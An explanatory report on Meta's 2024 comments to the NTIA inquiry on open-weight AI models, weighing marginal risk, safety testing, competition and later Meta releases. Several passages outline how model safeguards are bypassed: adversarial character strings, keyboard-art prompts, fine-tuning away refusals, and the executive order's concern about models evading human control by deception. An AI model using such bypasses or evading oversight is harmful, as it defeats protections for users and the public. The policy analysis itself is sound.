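# Meta's Comments to the NTIA Inquiry on Open-Weight AI Models, 2024

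## What NTIA asked, and why it mattered to Meta

In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department, advised President Biden against immediately restricting powerful AI models that anyone can download. It recommended that the government monitor their risks and keep open the option of restricting them later.

The advice appeared in NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report that drew heavily on public comments. Meta, which owns Facebook and develops the Llama language models, submitted a comment of about 48 pages. Meta lets people download Llama models if they accept its licence, and Meta (2024) argued that the government should leave developers free to release models this way.

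### What publishing the weights means

A language model uses a very large set of numbers, called weights, to turn an input, such as a typed question, into an output. During training, an algorithm processes enormous quantities of text and adjusts the weights until the model behaves roughly as its developer wants. Training is the expensive part, and anyone who obtains the finished weights avoids that expense. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) estimated that training Meta's Llama 2 models would cost about $6 million in rented computing, based on 3.3 million hours on Nvidia A100 chips at $1.80 an hour.

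The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own or a partner's servers. Customers send in text and receive text back, and the developer can monitor their use and cut off their access. A developer that publishes the weights loses most of this control.

Anyone can adapt an open-weight model, usually by fine-tuning it, which means training the finished model a little further on new data. A university might fine-tune a model on a language that was scarce in the original training data, while someone else might fine-tune the same model until it stops refusing dangerous requests, then share the altered copy. Either task takes far less money and skill than training a model from scratch.

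People can also run the model on their own machines. For a hospital or a bank, this is a large part of the attraction, because confidential records stay on its own computers. But the developer cannot see what the model is doing on someone else's computer, and so cannot moderate it.

The developer also cannot recall the model after releasing it. A hosting site such as Hugging Face can take the files down, but people who have already downloaded them can keep sharing them. NTIA gave the example of the French company Mistral, which released its Mixtral 8x7B model over BitTorrent, a file-sharing system with no central point of control. Weights can spread beyond the developer's control even after a limited release. Meta at first offered the original LLaMA, in early 2023, only to researchers, and Kapoor and colleagues cite that episode as evidence that restrictions on who may use a set of weights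 are hard to enforce.

Developers can lose control of closed models too, though more slowly. Users find prompts that bypass the safeguards, and some developers sell fine-tuning as a service, which can weaken the safeguards. But NTIA says the developer of a closed model can screen customers' fine-tuning data and add safety examples to it. Neither measure works reliably once the weights are public.

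### The executive order and its two tests

The inquiry began with Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023. The order was in force throughout the inquiry, though President Trump had revoked it by the end of January 2025 (Federal Register, 2025). Section 4.6 concerns "dual-use foundation models" with widely available weights (Federal Register, 2023). It says that publishing the weights can do a great deal for innovation but can also endanger security, for example because people can strip out a model's safeguards. The section gave the Secretary of Commerce, acting through the head of NTIA and consulting the Secretary of State, 270 days to hold a public consultation and send the President a report with policy and regulatory recommendations.

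The order defines a dual-use foundation model by its make-up and by what it can do. Its developer must have trained it on broad data, generally by self-supervision (learning from raw data without human labels). It must have at least tens of billions of parameters, which for present purposes means weights, and be useful in a wide range of contexts. Finally, it must show, or be easy to modify so that it shows, high performance at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the national economy, or public health or safety. The order offers three examples of such tasks:

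- making it substantially easier for non-experts to design, make, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- enabling powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting software flaws
- evading human control or oversight through deception or obfuscation.

The order's wording on modification sets a demanding standard for models with public weights. A model that declines to discuss nerve agents may still qualify if someone could easily train it to answer, and technical safeguards do not exempt a model under the order.

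The order also sets a training-compute threshold, which readers often confuse with this definition. Section 4.2 required companies developing potential dual-use models to tell the government about their training plans, their protection of the weights and the results of their safety tests. Until the Commerce Secretary set other criteria, this requirement covered any model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Section 4.2 did not forbid companies from publishing the weights of those models. Section 4.6 has no compute threshold, so a model could meet the definition, and fall within NTIA's inquiry, with far less training than 10^26 operations.

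NTIA interpreted "tens of billions" of parameters in the definition as at least 10 billion, and acknowledged that this left many highly capable models with public weights outside the scope of its report. It added that better designs and training methods could let small models do what had once required large ones.

### The questions

NTIA (2024) announced its request for comment, a published list of questions that anyone may answer in writing, on 21 February 2024. The Federal Register (2024), the government's official journal, printed it on 26 February with a closing date of 27 March. Richards (2024), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, repeated the Chamber's concern that the 30-day comment period was too short. On 5 April, NTIA (2024) announced that it had received 332 written comments. The order's 270-day deadline was 26 July, and NTIA released its report on 30 July.

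NTIA's request, *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, has nine numbered groups of questions, most with several parts. In the first, NTIA asked how to define "open" and "widely available", whether a model becomes widely available when 10,000 organisations have it or a million, and how long open models take to catch up with closed ones. Two long groups cover the risks of public weights compared with private ones, and the benefits for competition, research, security and civil rights. In a short group, NTIA asked whether releasing other components, such as training data or code, would change those risks or benefits.

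The remaining questions are more practical. NTIA asked which tests could reveal a model's dangers before release, and whether anyone could regain control of weights already in circulation, at what cost and how reliably. It also asked how licences affect competition, what role the government should play in "supporting or restricting" the availability of weights, and whether hosting services should refuse models that fail safety standards. In the eighth group, on policies that would last, NTIA asked whether 10^26 operations was a useful long-term measure of risk, and in the ninth it invited comments on anything else.

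Little in the document suggests that NTIA had already decided on restrictions. Its background section discusses the benefits of open models for several paragraphs before turning to the dangers, and it lists Meta among the developers whose releases had "fostered an ecosystem" of more open AI. Still, the tone offered Meta little reassurance, because its strategy depended on public weights and the questions included how to prevent wide access to weights and who should be denied it.

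### Marginal risk

Much of the argument over these questions is about marginal risk, the risk that publishing a model's weights adds beyond what people can already do without them. If a would-be poisoner can find a recipe in an hour with a search engine and in fifty minutes with a downloaded model, the marginal risk of releasing that model comes only from the ten minutes saved.

The term reached this debate through a group of researchers centred on Stanford and Princeton. In a policy brief of December 2023 they urged people to compare open models with closed ones and with existing technology, as *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting at Columbia University, recounts. Kapoor and colleagues turned the suggestion into a method in a paper dated 27 February 2024. Their procedure has six steps. An analyst should:

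1. name the threat and the people who might carry it out
2. describe the risk that exists without open models
3. describe the existing defences
4. show evidence of what open models add
5. ask how easily society could defend itself against the addition
6. state the assumptions and uncertainties.

They then checked seven published studies of misuse against the list and found the analysis incomplete in six. They added that an incomplete study is not necessarily wrong, but does not by itself show that open models have increased the risk. They also tried the list on two risks themselves. They judged the marginal risk low for automated discovery of software flaws, because attackers already had such tools and defenders could use the models as well. They considered it considerable for fake sexual images of real people, because open image models can learn to depict a particular person, run on a phone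 or a laptop, and had already done demonstrable harm.

So the method does not automatically favour open models, although it puts the burden of evidence on whoever alleges a danger. The paper acknowledges that the method offers no way to weigh benefits against risks and cannot deal with dangers nobody has thought of. The paper also sets aside scenarios in which AI systems take over, so its analysis largely leaves out the third danger in the executive order, the evasion of human control.

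Meta cites the February paper by name when it asks NTIA to judge open models by their marginal risk. One of the paper's 25 authors was Joelle Pineau, then Meta's vice president for AI research, though the paper carries the usual statement that its authors do not speak for their employers. NTIA knew of the group's work before Meta wrote. Its request cites the group's December brief, and the February paper appeared a week after the request. NTIA also asked commenters to compare the security risks of open weights with those of closed models and with those of "other types of software systems and information resources", which are the two comparisons that marginal risk requires. On the day comments closed, members of the research group made the same case to NTIA in a submission published by Stanford HAI (2024), the university's institute for human-centred AI, so Meta was one of several sources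 for the idea.

NTIA adopted the marginal-risk test in July and made it stricter. To count as marginal in the report, a risk or benefit has to be greater for open models than for both closed models and other technology, including smaller AI models. When a policy would restrict weights, the risk or benefit also has to exceed what models already in circulation make possible, because no rule can recall those models. A new model that might look alarming compared with a search engine adds almost nothing to what people can do with an equally capable model that thousands downloaded last year. Applied mechanically, the test would let developers use each release to justify the next. NTIA recognized this problem and wrote that the existence of unsafe models does not make it wise to distribute another equally unsafe one.

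### What Meta had at stake

Llama 2 was Meta's main public language model when the inquiry opened. Meta had released it in July 2023 for research and commercial use, under its own licence and an acceptable use policy that bans uses such as illegal activity and deliberate deception. Meta calls this "open source". The term is contentious because traditional open-source licences do not restrict how people use the software, and Meta did not publish the model's training data. "Open-weight" is more exact, and NTIA's term "open foundation model" means much the same thing.

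Llama 2 met the order's test for size but not its test for training compute. Its largest version has 70 billion parameters, which is within "tens of billions", but its training used far fewer than 10^26 operations. Nvidia rates the A100 at a peak of about 3.1 × 10^14 operations a second for the kind of arithmetic that training mostly uses, so 3.3 million hours could have yielded at most 3.7 × 10^24 operations, about one twenty-seventh of the threshold. To be a dual-use foundation model, Llama 2 also had to be dangerous enough, or easily able to become so, and the order gave no way to measure that. NTIA's report calls Llama 2 an open foundation model, a term its glossary reserves for dual-use models with public weights.

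A restriction would have done little to Llama 2, because its weights were already out, but it could have affected Meta's later models. Meta told NTIA that it had engaged outside specialists to test for chemical, biological and other weapons risks "to support the future release of large foundation models", and it cited estimates that training a next-generation model would cost more than $1 billion within a few years. It therefore had good reason to care whether it would need permission to release such models. Meta filed its comments on the last day, 27 March, and Nick Clegg, its president of global affairs, argued against limits in an interview for Bloomberg Law's *Meta Says Limits on Sharing AI Technology May Dim US Influence* (2024).

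NTIA could not have imposed such limits itself. It describes its role as advising the President on telecommunications and information policy, and section 4.6 called only for recommendations. Any restriction would have required further action by the President, Congress or an agency with the power to regulate. But the President had already shown that he was willing to act without new legislation. He based the reporting duties in section 4.2 on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that gives the government powers over private industry for national defence.

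## What Meta argued, and what it reserved for itself

Meta mainly asked that developers be allowed to decide which parts of a model to publish. Most of its submission argues that publishing the weights is usually safer and more useful than keeping them secret, while a smaller part explains why Meta might sometimes keep them secret anyway.

### Outside scrutiny and the weakness of secrecy

Meta argued that publishing a model lets anyone with the skill examine it and find faults that the developer's own staff would miss. A closed developer relies mainly on its employees. Meta reported that developers had sent it dozens of bug reports and suggestions about Llama 2, which led to changes in the next generation of models. It also cited BlenderBot 2, an early Meta chatbot that researchers found ways to trick into remembering misinformation. Meta made BlenderBot 3 more resistant, but anyone still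 running BlenderBot 2 kept the flaw.

Meta compared releasing model weights to computer security, where engineers have long published code so that others can attack it. It credited the open-source community with finding and fixing the Heartbleed, Shellshock, Spectre and Meltdown security flaws. But Heartbleed sat in widely used public code for about two years before anyone reported it, and Spectre and Meltdown were flaws in processors.

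Outside researchers can do some testing without the weights. Meta cited researchers who had used pictures made of keyboard characters to get past the safeguards of both open and closed models. Other research does need the weights, such as the work on watermarking, which hides a pattern in a model's text so that software can recognize it later. A team at the University of Maryland developed watermarking using OPT, a language model that Meta released in 2022.

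Meta argued that secrecy creates "an illusion of security" because employees can steal weights, outsiders can break in, and some attackers can copy a model by studying its answers. If a closed model leaks, Meta said, only its developer knows enough to limit the damage. Meta also expected open models to match closed ones soon, which would make secrecy matter less. As an example of an insider attack, it cited the case of a Google employee whom US prosecutors had charged that month with stealing AI trade secrets. Those charges concerned the chips and software in Google's data centres, so the case is evidence of theft at AI companies but not of stolen weights.

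In its comments to NTIA, Meta described the release of the first LLaMA as an example of careful, gradual publication. It did not mention that the model's weights had leaked beyond the researchers it had approved.

The chance of theft makes secrecy less valuable, but not worthless. A theft may never happen, or may happen after defenders have had a year to prepare, and a thief may not share the weights with everyone. Meta seems to agree for its own unreleased frontier models. It told NTIA that it treats their weights as core intellectual property, restricts them to staff who need them, and watches for insider threats.

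### The phishing example

Meta worked through only one example of marginal risk. It chose phishing, in which criminals send emails that trick people into revealing a password or installing malicious software. Meta reasoned as follows:

1. Phishing existed long before language models, and criminals do not need a model to write the emails.
2. A model could write sophisticated emails in bulk, but harm occurs only when someone receives an email and acts on it.
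3. The best defences therefore work at the receiving end. They include software that detects phishing, which can itself use a language model, and logins that require more than a password.
4. These defences work however the criminal wrote the email, so restricting access to models is the wrong remedy.

Meta's argument about remedies is better than its argument about risk. Suppose a gang sends 100,000 phishing emails and one recipient in a thousand falls for them, producing 100 victims. If a model helps the gang tailor each email and the rate rises to three in a thousand, there are 300 victims, even though each still had to click. Researchers can measure whether models have that effect. Meta cited research on how well models detect phishing but gave no figure for how much they help phishers.

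Phishing is also an easy case for open models. A fake message from the accounts department looks much like a real one, so the developer of a closed model would struggle to tell which customers were writing fakes, and open weights probably add little risk. They add more when a request is plainly harmful and the developer of a closed model could block it. Meta did not work through such a case, though it borrowed its method from Kapoor and colleagues, who had found a considerable marginal risk in fake sexual images of real people.

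Meta replied that the safeguards on closed models fail too, and cited an attack by Andy Zou and colleagues. They found that adding a string of odd-looking characters to a request could make a chatbot comply. Zou's team developed these strings on open models derived from Meta's LLaMA, then found that they also worked on closed ones. The attack supports Meta's point, but it also shows that open weights can help people attack closed models.

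### What American restrictions would cost

In question 2.f, NTIA asked which risks of open weights were the most severe and which the most likely. Meta answered that the most severe risk would be for the United States to restrict open models while other countries continued to support them. This reply is partly explained by Meta's decision to answer the question together with the previous one, which was about differences between countries. But Meta did not rank any of the dangers NTIA had listed, such as threats to public health, infrastructure or defence. It addressed those briefly, saying that malicious groups will use any technology they can, open or closed.

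Meta reasoned that developers around the world build on whatever good models they can get, so American models would give the United States influence over technical standards and international AI rules. If American companies cannot publish their models, Meta argued, other countries will gladly supply theirs, some shaped by censorship. As evidence that rivals were ready, it listed models from Tencent, Baidu and Alibaba in China and from a research institute in the United Arab Emirates, relying largely on the developers' own claims. Baidu's Ernie 4.0 weakens the list because it was a closed model. It was a sign that China could compete in AI, but not that Baidu would replace American open models.

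One of the two precedents Meta offered was encryption. In the 1990s the US government limited the strength of the encryption in web browsers that American companies sold abroad. Meta called these controls counterproductive, and the government later removed many of them. The comparison is fair in one respect, since people can easily copy both encryption software and model weights, and foreign developers can produce their own. But strong encryption mainly protects the people who use it, whereas Executive Order 14110 was concerned with models that could help people attack others.

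The other precedent involves Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company. After the US government put Huawei on a trade blacklist in 2019, American companies were unsure whether they could still work with it on technical standards for 5G mobile networks, and some held back. Meta wrote that this "facilitated market dominance by Huawei" until the government clarified its rules. The passage Meta quoted mentions only uncertainty and reduced American participation. The episode is a good reason to write clear rules, but it is weak evidence about what a clear restriction on a few dangerous models would do.

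Meta made a legal argument in one sentence, writing that the US government had historically accepted that the First Amendment's free speech protections cover some kinds of software. Meta did not say whether those protections would extend to model weights.

### Competition, research and government

Meta's economic argument was that few organizations can afford to train a model, so a good free one sets a "floor" for competition. Nobody can charge much for a model that is no better than the free one. Meta had already done something similar with PyTorch, its free software for building AI models, which had attracted more than 2,400 contributors. Over 800 applicants had sought Meta's grants for socially useful work with Llama 2. One project, at the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute, aimed to match cancer patients with clinical trials.

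Meta's evidence often concerns AI in general. Meta cited an estimate that foundation models could add between $2.6 trillion and $4.4 trillion to the world economy, but did not estimate how much of that depends on open weights. Only some of the government uses it listed involve open models. NASA and IBM published a foundation model for satellite data, which IBM adapted to map floods and wildfires. But the entry for the National Institutes of Health is a collection of medical scans, and the Defense Department's is a drone project that used TensorFlow, Google's free software for building models. The government could restrict the weights of powerful models without affecting either.

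### Safety tests and concessions

Meta answered fears about safety largely by describing its work on Llama 2. It told NTIA that more than 350 people, including specialists in cybersecurity, election fraud and civil rights, had red-teamed the model, meaning they tried to make it produce harmful responses. They tried to get it to help with crimes such as human trafficking, using hypothetical questions, misspellings and long conversations. Meta also tested whether Llama 2 could help someone produce nuclear, biological, chemical or cyber weapons. At the 2023 DEF CON hacking conference in Las Vegas, over 2,500 hackers tested Llama 2 and models from other companies.

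Meta described its testing but gave few results. It did not tell NTIA how often the testers succeeded or how serious the failures were, and for the weapons tests it cited Llama 2's technical paper. It did not compare the help Llama 2 gave with the help available from a search engine or a closed model, which is necessary to assess marginal risk. Meta also did not report repeating the weapons tests on a copy whose safeguards had been removed by fine-tuning, an important omission because the executive order covered models that people could easily modify to be dangerous.

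Meta had also released safety tools for other developers. Llama Guard is a separate model that flags problematic content in a chatbot's inputs and outputs. CyberSecEval is a set of cybersecurity tests, which Meta used on one of its coding models before release. Both help companies that want to offer a safe product, but someone who downloads Llama 2 to do harm can run it without Llama Guard.

Meta acknowledged that testing was immature. It wrote that experts did not agree on how to measure certain risks, and that red-teaming was expensive and limited by the testers' expertise. It concluded that the government should not yet require particular tests. The same uncertainty weakens Meta's claim that responsible open release reduces the risks of foundation models, because Meta had no agreed way to measure those risks.

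Meta's most important concessions concern what happens after release. It acknowledged that a developer cannot patch an open model as it can ordinary software. When NTIA asked how anyone could regain control of weights already released, Meta replied that determined, capable and well-resourced people could overcome every method it knew of. It therefore concentrated on assessing models before release, so an irreversible decision depends on tests that, by Meta's own account, experts had not agreed on.

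Meta also conceded that a "sophisticated and resourced" developer could remove a model's safeguards. This probably overstates the difficulty, since fine-tuning takes little skill and few resources.

### The right not to publish

Meta told NTIA that its open-source strategy was "not absolute" and that it decided case by case whether to release a model openly. It had recently limited Audiobox, a model that generates speech and other sounds, to a small group of researchers because people might use it to impersonate someone's voice. The public got only a demonstration and a research paper. Meta had also held back a model that decodes images from a person's brain activity, and it gave no reason.

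The Audiobox decision is hard to reconcile with a strict marginal-risk test. Voice cloning was already available elsewhere. NTIA recounts that in January 2024 someone used a closed model to imitate President Biden in calls discouraging New Hampshire voters. Meta may have thought that a downloadable model would still add to the danger, but it did not present the comparison it wanted the government to make.

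Meta also withheld the training data for its commercially licensed models, and argued that forcing companies to share such data would greatly increase the risk to privacy. It added that developers do not need the original data to fine-tune a model. But without the data, outsiders cannot directly check what a model learned from, which limits the scrutiny that Meta gave as a main reason for openness.

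Meta also wrote that publishing a model might not make business sense "at first, or even at all", because training costs so much. A company following Meta's recommended approach could therefore keep a model closed even if it were perfectly safe.

Meta reserved some control over its published models through its licence, which is why calling them "open source" is disputed. Llama 2's licence banned certain uses and required separate permission for any company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when the model came out. The permission requirement affected Meta's largest competitors and had little to do with safety. In July 2023 the Open Source Initiative, the nonprofit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, said Llama 2 was not open source because Meta restricted its use, according to Entrepreneur's *Mark Zuckerberg Says Apple’s ‘Constrained’ Platform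 Is the ‘Major Reason’ He’s Pushing*.

Meta told NTIA that "open source" had a clear meaning for ordinary software but not for AI, and noted that the director of the Open Source Initiative had said existing licences might not suit AI models. It proposed counting a model as open if its weights were publicly available for research and commercial use, a definition that fits Llama 2.

In a joint comment to NTIA, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU, 2024), the Center for American Progress, the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights and others proposed a more demanding definition of openness, based on which parts of a system people can inspect, which they can reuse and which they can build on. By that standard, Llama 2 is easy to build on but only partly open to inspection. This definition is more useful than arguing over one label because it separates what Meta shared from what it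 withheld.

The ACLU and its coalition partners supported openness and urged NTIA to recognize its benefits for civil rights. But they warned that large companies might benefit from other people's work on their open models and later "withdraw commitments to openness", knowing that smaller developers could not afford to compete alone. NTIA quoted the warning in an endnote to its discussion of how open models can strengthen already dominant companies.

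### What Meta released afterwards

At first Meta became more open. On 23 July 2024, a week before NTIA published its report, Meta released the weights of Llama 3.1, whose largest version had 405 billion parameters. In a letter published that day, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote of keeping Llama open "generation after generation". Entrepreneur reported that a major reason for keeping it open was his frustration with the limits Apple had placed on Meta's products. He did not want to depend on another company's AI in the same way.

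In April 2025 Meta released the weights of two Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick, and previewed a much larger one, Behemoth, without releasing its weights. Zuckerberg was more cautious in a public letter on 30 July, Meta's *Personal Superintelligence*. He wrote that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would raise new safety concerns, and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful'*, took this as a sign that Meta might be preparing to publish less.

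That reading looks right for the following year. Meta's next main model series was Muse Spark, and Meta Superintelligence Labs, the company's new AI group, presented an upgraded version in *Introducing Muse Spark 1.1* in July 2026. Meta appears not to have released the weights of these early versions.

In August Meta released a small open model, Muse Glimmer. Davison (2026), in *Meta launches open AI model*, reported that Glimmer had 30 billion parameters and an Apache 2.0 licence, a standard open-source licence without Llama 2's list of banned uses. On the same day Meta said it would give developers access to Muse Spark 1.2, a more powerful model, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI* (2026). The article described only Glimmer as open source.

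Zuckerberg also published a 6,500-word essay in favour of open AI that day, and Meta promised more open-weight models soon, BNN Bloomberg reported in *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026). On 15 October, Meta released a far larger one, Muse Spark Open. It has 816 billion parameters, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), but only 42 billion are active at a time, which helps it run on high-end Apple desktop computers. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, judged it the strongest American open model by a wide margin, though still behind the best Chinese ones.

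All of this is consistent with what Meta told NTIA, which was that it might withhold a model for safety, cost or business reasons and would decide model by model. Zuckerberg's July 2024 letter is harder to reconcile with what followed, although he was writing about Llama, and Muse is a different series.

Meta asked the government not to restrict open weights partly because they benefit small companies, researchers and American diplomacy. The main weakness in this policy argument is that those benefits depend on American companies continuing to publish strong models, which Meta did not commit to doing. For about a year and a half, between Llama 4 and Muse Spark Open, Meta seems to have published no new model close to its best.

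The coalition was therefore partly right. It had expected companies to withdraw from a position of strength, once their open models had served their purpose. Meta did pull back, but while it was struggling to keep up with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, as The Philadelphia Inquirer noted. It returned to large open models when Chinese companies were leading in them, and Deccan Chronicle's *Meta Unveils New 'Open' AI Model To Rival Chinese Competition* (2026) presented the October release as a response to those rivals. Competition explains this pattern at least as well as safety does, though Meta's public statements do not show how much each mattered.

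Meta's retreat also affected only new models. People who had built products on Llama could keep using the weights they had downloaded, because Meta could not take back a released model, whether it was useful or dangerous.

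## Where other commenters disagreed, and what has happened since

The commenters who urged caution based their case on the fact that nobody can recall a model's weights once they are published. Few asked for an immediate ban. Most wanted the government to prepare for models more dangerous than Llama 2, so their disagreement with Meta was narrower than it first appears.

### The case for caution

OpenAI (2024), which sells access to its main models but does not release their weights, said that a developer who publishes weights gives up the ability to detect and disrupt misuse. With Microsoft, it had recently caught several state-linked hacking groups using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and disrupted their work. It could do this only because the hackers did not have the weights and had to use its service.

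The episode is good evidence of a developer's control over closed models but weaker evidence about harm, because OpenAI had said in February 2024 that its models gave such groups only limited help. NTIA also noted that the hackers had chosen closed models although open ones were available. Hackers have also done so since. In November 2025 Anthropic, which does not release the weights of its Claude models, reported that Chinese state-sponsored hackers had used Claude against about 30 organizations before it detected them and banned their accounts. Hackers may accept the risk of being watched as long as the best models are closed, so OpenAI's argument gets stronger as open models catch up.

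Caleb Withers of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, challenged the comparison with open-source software. Publishing ordinary code helps people find flaws that would hurt its users. *Response to NTIA Request for Comment* (Withers, 2024) argued that a powerful model can also be dangerous because of what its users do with it, and having more people examine the model does not remove that danger. People also cannot read a model's weights as they read code, which limits the outside scrutiny Meta valued. Withers added that a foreign government could fine-tune a public model on secret data, such as its own collection of hacking tools, and so get more from it than public tests would suggest.

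RAND, a policy research organization, favoured structured access, which means giving selected users specific kinds of access to a model without publishing its weights. NTIA quotes RAND's comment that developers most often do this through an online interface for researchers, small businesses or the public. RAND also accepted that publishing weights can help safety research, and warned that any controls should consider which foreign developers could build an equally capable model.

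The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Response to NTIA RFC on Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) gave the most detailed warning about biology. It described Evo, an open model that generates DNA, RNA and protein sequences. Evo's developers had excluded viruses that infect humans, animals and plants from its training data as a safety measure. Less than a month after the release, someone fine-tuned Evo on data about the protein shells of a group of viruses that infect people. Those viruses are a standard tool of gene therapy and are not known to cause disease, but the case showed how quickly an outsider can put back data that a developer deliberately left out.

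The Center wanted the government to prepare narrow export controls for models that could help start a pandemic, but did not propose imposing them yet. The Center for AI Policy's *NTIA Comment on Foundation Models With Open Weights* (2024) went further and asked the government to keep the weights of high-risk models from becoming widely available.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2024) was mainly concerned that people could lose control of powerful autonomous systems. NTIA barely discussed this danger, reasoning that AI agents could not yet carry out complex or open-ended tasks by themselves. That reason is now much weaker, because by late 2026 agents could often complete programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

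Many commenters, not only technology companies, supported openness. The Open Source Initiative's *Compelling responses to NTIA’s AI Open Model Weights RFC* summarizes comments from the Wikimedia Foundation, the research group EleutherAI and others who saw open models as a check on corporate power or a help to poorer countries. The Initiative supports openness and selected the comments itself, so the summary cannot show how commenters divided overall. New America's Open Technology Institute (2024) urged policies to encourage a strong open-source AI ecosystem. The federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, thought responsibly developed open models would probably be less prone to harm and misuse than models the public could not audit.

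Meta had a commercial interest in open models and OpenAI in closed ones, though OpenAI told NTIA that the best American AI ecosystem would include both. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned NTIA about AI companies that exaggerate the dangers of open models to protect themselves from competition.

### Does release add danger?

Fake sexual images are the clearest evidence that it does. Thorn, a nonprofit that works against child sexual abuse, told NTIA that offenders were already using open models to produce abuse images of children. NTIA agreed that open models make such images easier to produce, while the developer of a closed model can more easily block the requests. But the models involved have well under 10 billion parameters, so a restriction based on the executive order's definition would have missed them.

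The evidence on hacking was weaker. NTIA cited a report by the security company CrowdStrike that criminals had used Llama 2. In the main text of its own report, NTIA wrote that the model "may have helped" attackers obtain employees' login details, but in an endnote it stated this as fact. Neither passage compares Llama 2's help with what the attackers could have got elsewhere.

NTIA wrote that no current model, open or closed, helped people with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons beyond what they could find on the internet. The endnote to that sentence cites only a possible counterexample, Google's protein-structure program AlphaFold, and no supporting study.

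The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security described the evidence more carefully. Several small studies had found that people with a language model were not significantly better at planning a biological attack than people with only a search engine, but small studies can easily miss a real effect. In OpenAI's study, experts with GPT-4 scored higher on all five measures, though none of the differences was statistically significant. Nobody had tested models trained specifically on virology, or language models used together with biological design tools.

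Developers became less sure in 2025 that their models lacked dangerous capabilities. That May, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In July, OpenAI took similar precautions with ChatGPT agent, while saying it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm. The International AI Safety Report, an expert assessment chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, noted in February 2026 that several developers had added safeguards because they could not rule out this kind of risk.

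Those decisions were precautions, and a laboratory trial published in early 2026 gave a more reassuring result. The research group Active Site had 153 novices attempt biology tasks over eight weeks, some with mid-2025 language models and the rest with only the internet. The group with models was not significantly more likely to complete the core sequence of tasks. It did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, but those differences were not significant either.

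All this evidence is about closed models. Anyone who has a model's weights can remove its safeguards cheaply, so a fair test of an open model has to measure what it can do without them. OpenAI had recommended to NTIA that developers test the ways a malicious user could feasibly modify a model before they release it. It did this in August 2025 with gpt-oss, its first open-weight language model since GPT-2, by fine-tuning the model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. The fine-tuned version was still weaker than o3, one of OpenAI's closed models, and only slightly better at biology than existing open models.

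So NTIA's statement can no longer be assumed to hold for all models, but nobody has shown that an open model has made a weapon easier to build. A larger version of the Active Site trial could come close to settling the question. It would need to compare people using the internet alone, people using a closed model with its safeguards on, and people using the best open model with its safeguards off.

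### How far behind are open models?

NTIA asked how far open models trail closed ones, because a lag gives the government time to study new dangers before everyone can download a model that poses them. Meta replied that no general estimate was possible, because the answer depended on factors such as each developer's business model.

Other commenters were willing to guess how long open models take to match closed ones. Unlearn.AI, a company that uses AI in clinical trials, said six months to a year, and the Center for AI Policy said about a year and a half. Hugging Face (2024) gave no figure, but said that a comparable open model had followed every recent prominent closed one.

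Stability AI, which publishes image models, argued that the gap between closed and open models was shrinking. It counted 28 months from OpenAI's GPT-2 to a comparable open model, and eight from GPT-3.5 to Llama 2. The first figure is misleading because OpenAI itself published the full weights of GPT-2 in November 2019, nine months after announcing the model.

Meta's example of convergence was that Llama 2 outperformed GPT-3, but Llama 2 came out in July 2023, three years after GPT-3. By then OpenAI had also released GPT-4, and Meta's technical paper on Llama 2 acknowledged that the model was still far behind GPT-4. The first open model that could plausibly compete with GPT-4 was Llama 3.1, which came out 16 months after it, so the Center for AI Policy's estimate was about right for that model.

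Withers expected the gap to widen because training costs were rising, top developers were publishing less about their methods, and good training data was getting harder to find. He pointed to Mistral, which had just kept the weights of its largest model private after publishing those of its previous flagships.

The gap between open and closed models narrowed, though Withers's reasons were sound. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published R1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, about four months after OpenAI previewed its first model of that kind. The research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that open models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. In December the UK's AI Security Institute estimated the gap at four to eight months. Withers had been thinking mainly of Western companies, and Meta did stop publishing models close to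 its best for a while, but Chinese developers took its place.

These averages may overstate open models' abilities, because developers can tune models to well-known tests. In September 2025 the US government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, compared a DeepSeek model with leading American ones. It found the widest differences in software engineering and cybersecurity, where the best American model solved over 20% more tasks. Open models could be three months behind in general knowledge but a year behind in hacking, so the most useful measurement for policy would be how long they take to match closed models on specific dangerous abilities, tested with questions that no developer has seen.

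### Is training compute a useful measure of risk?

To compare a model with the executive order's threshold of 10^26 operations, researchers commonly estimate its training compute like this:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or part of a word. For each token, a model performs about two operations per parameter to make its prediction, and about four more to calculate how to adjust its weights. Some newer models, including Muse Spark Open, use only some of their parameters for each token, so only those count toward the number of operations.

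The table applies the formula to the developers' published figures.

| Model | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Estimated operations | Share of 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evo (2024) | 7 billion | about 0.3 trillion | 1.3 × 10^22 | 0.01% |
| Llama 3 8B (2024) | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10^23 | 0.7% |
| Llama 2 70B (2023) | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10^23 | 0.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | 3% |
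| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | 38% |

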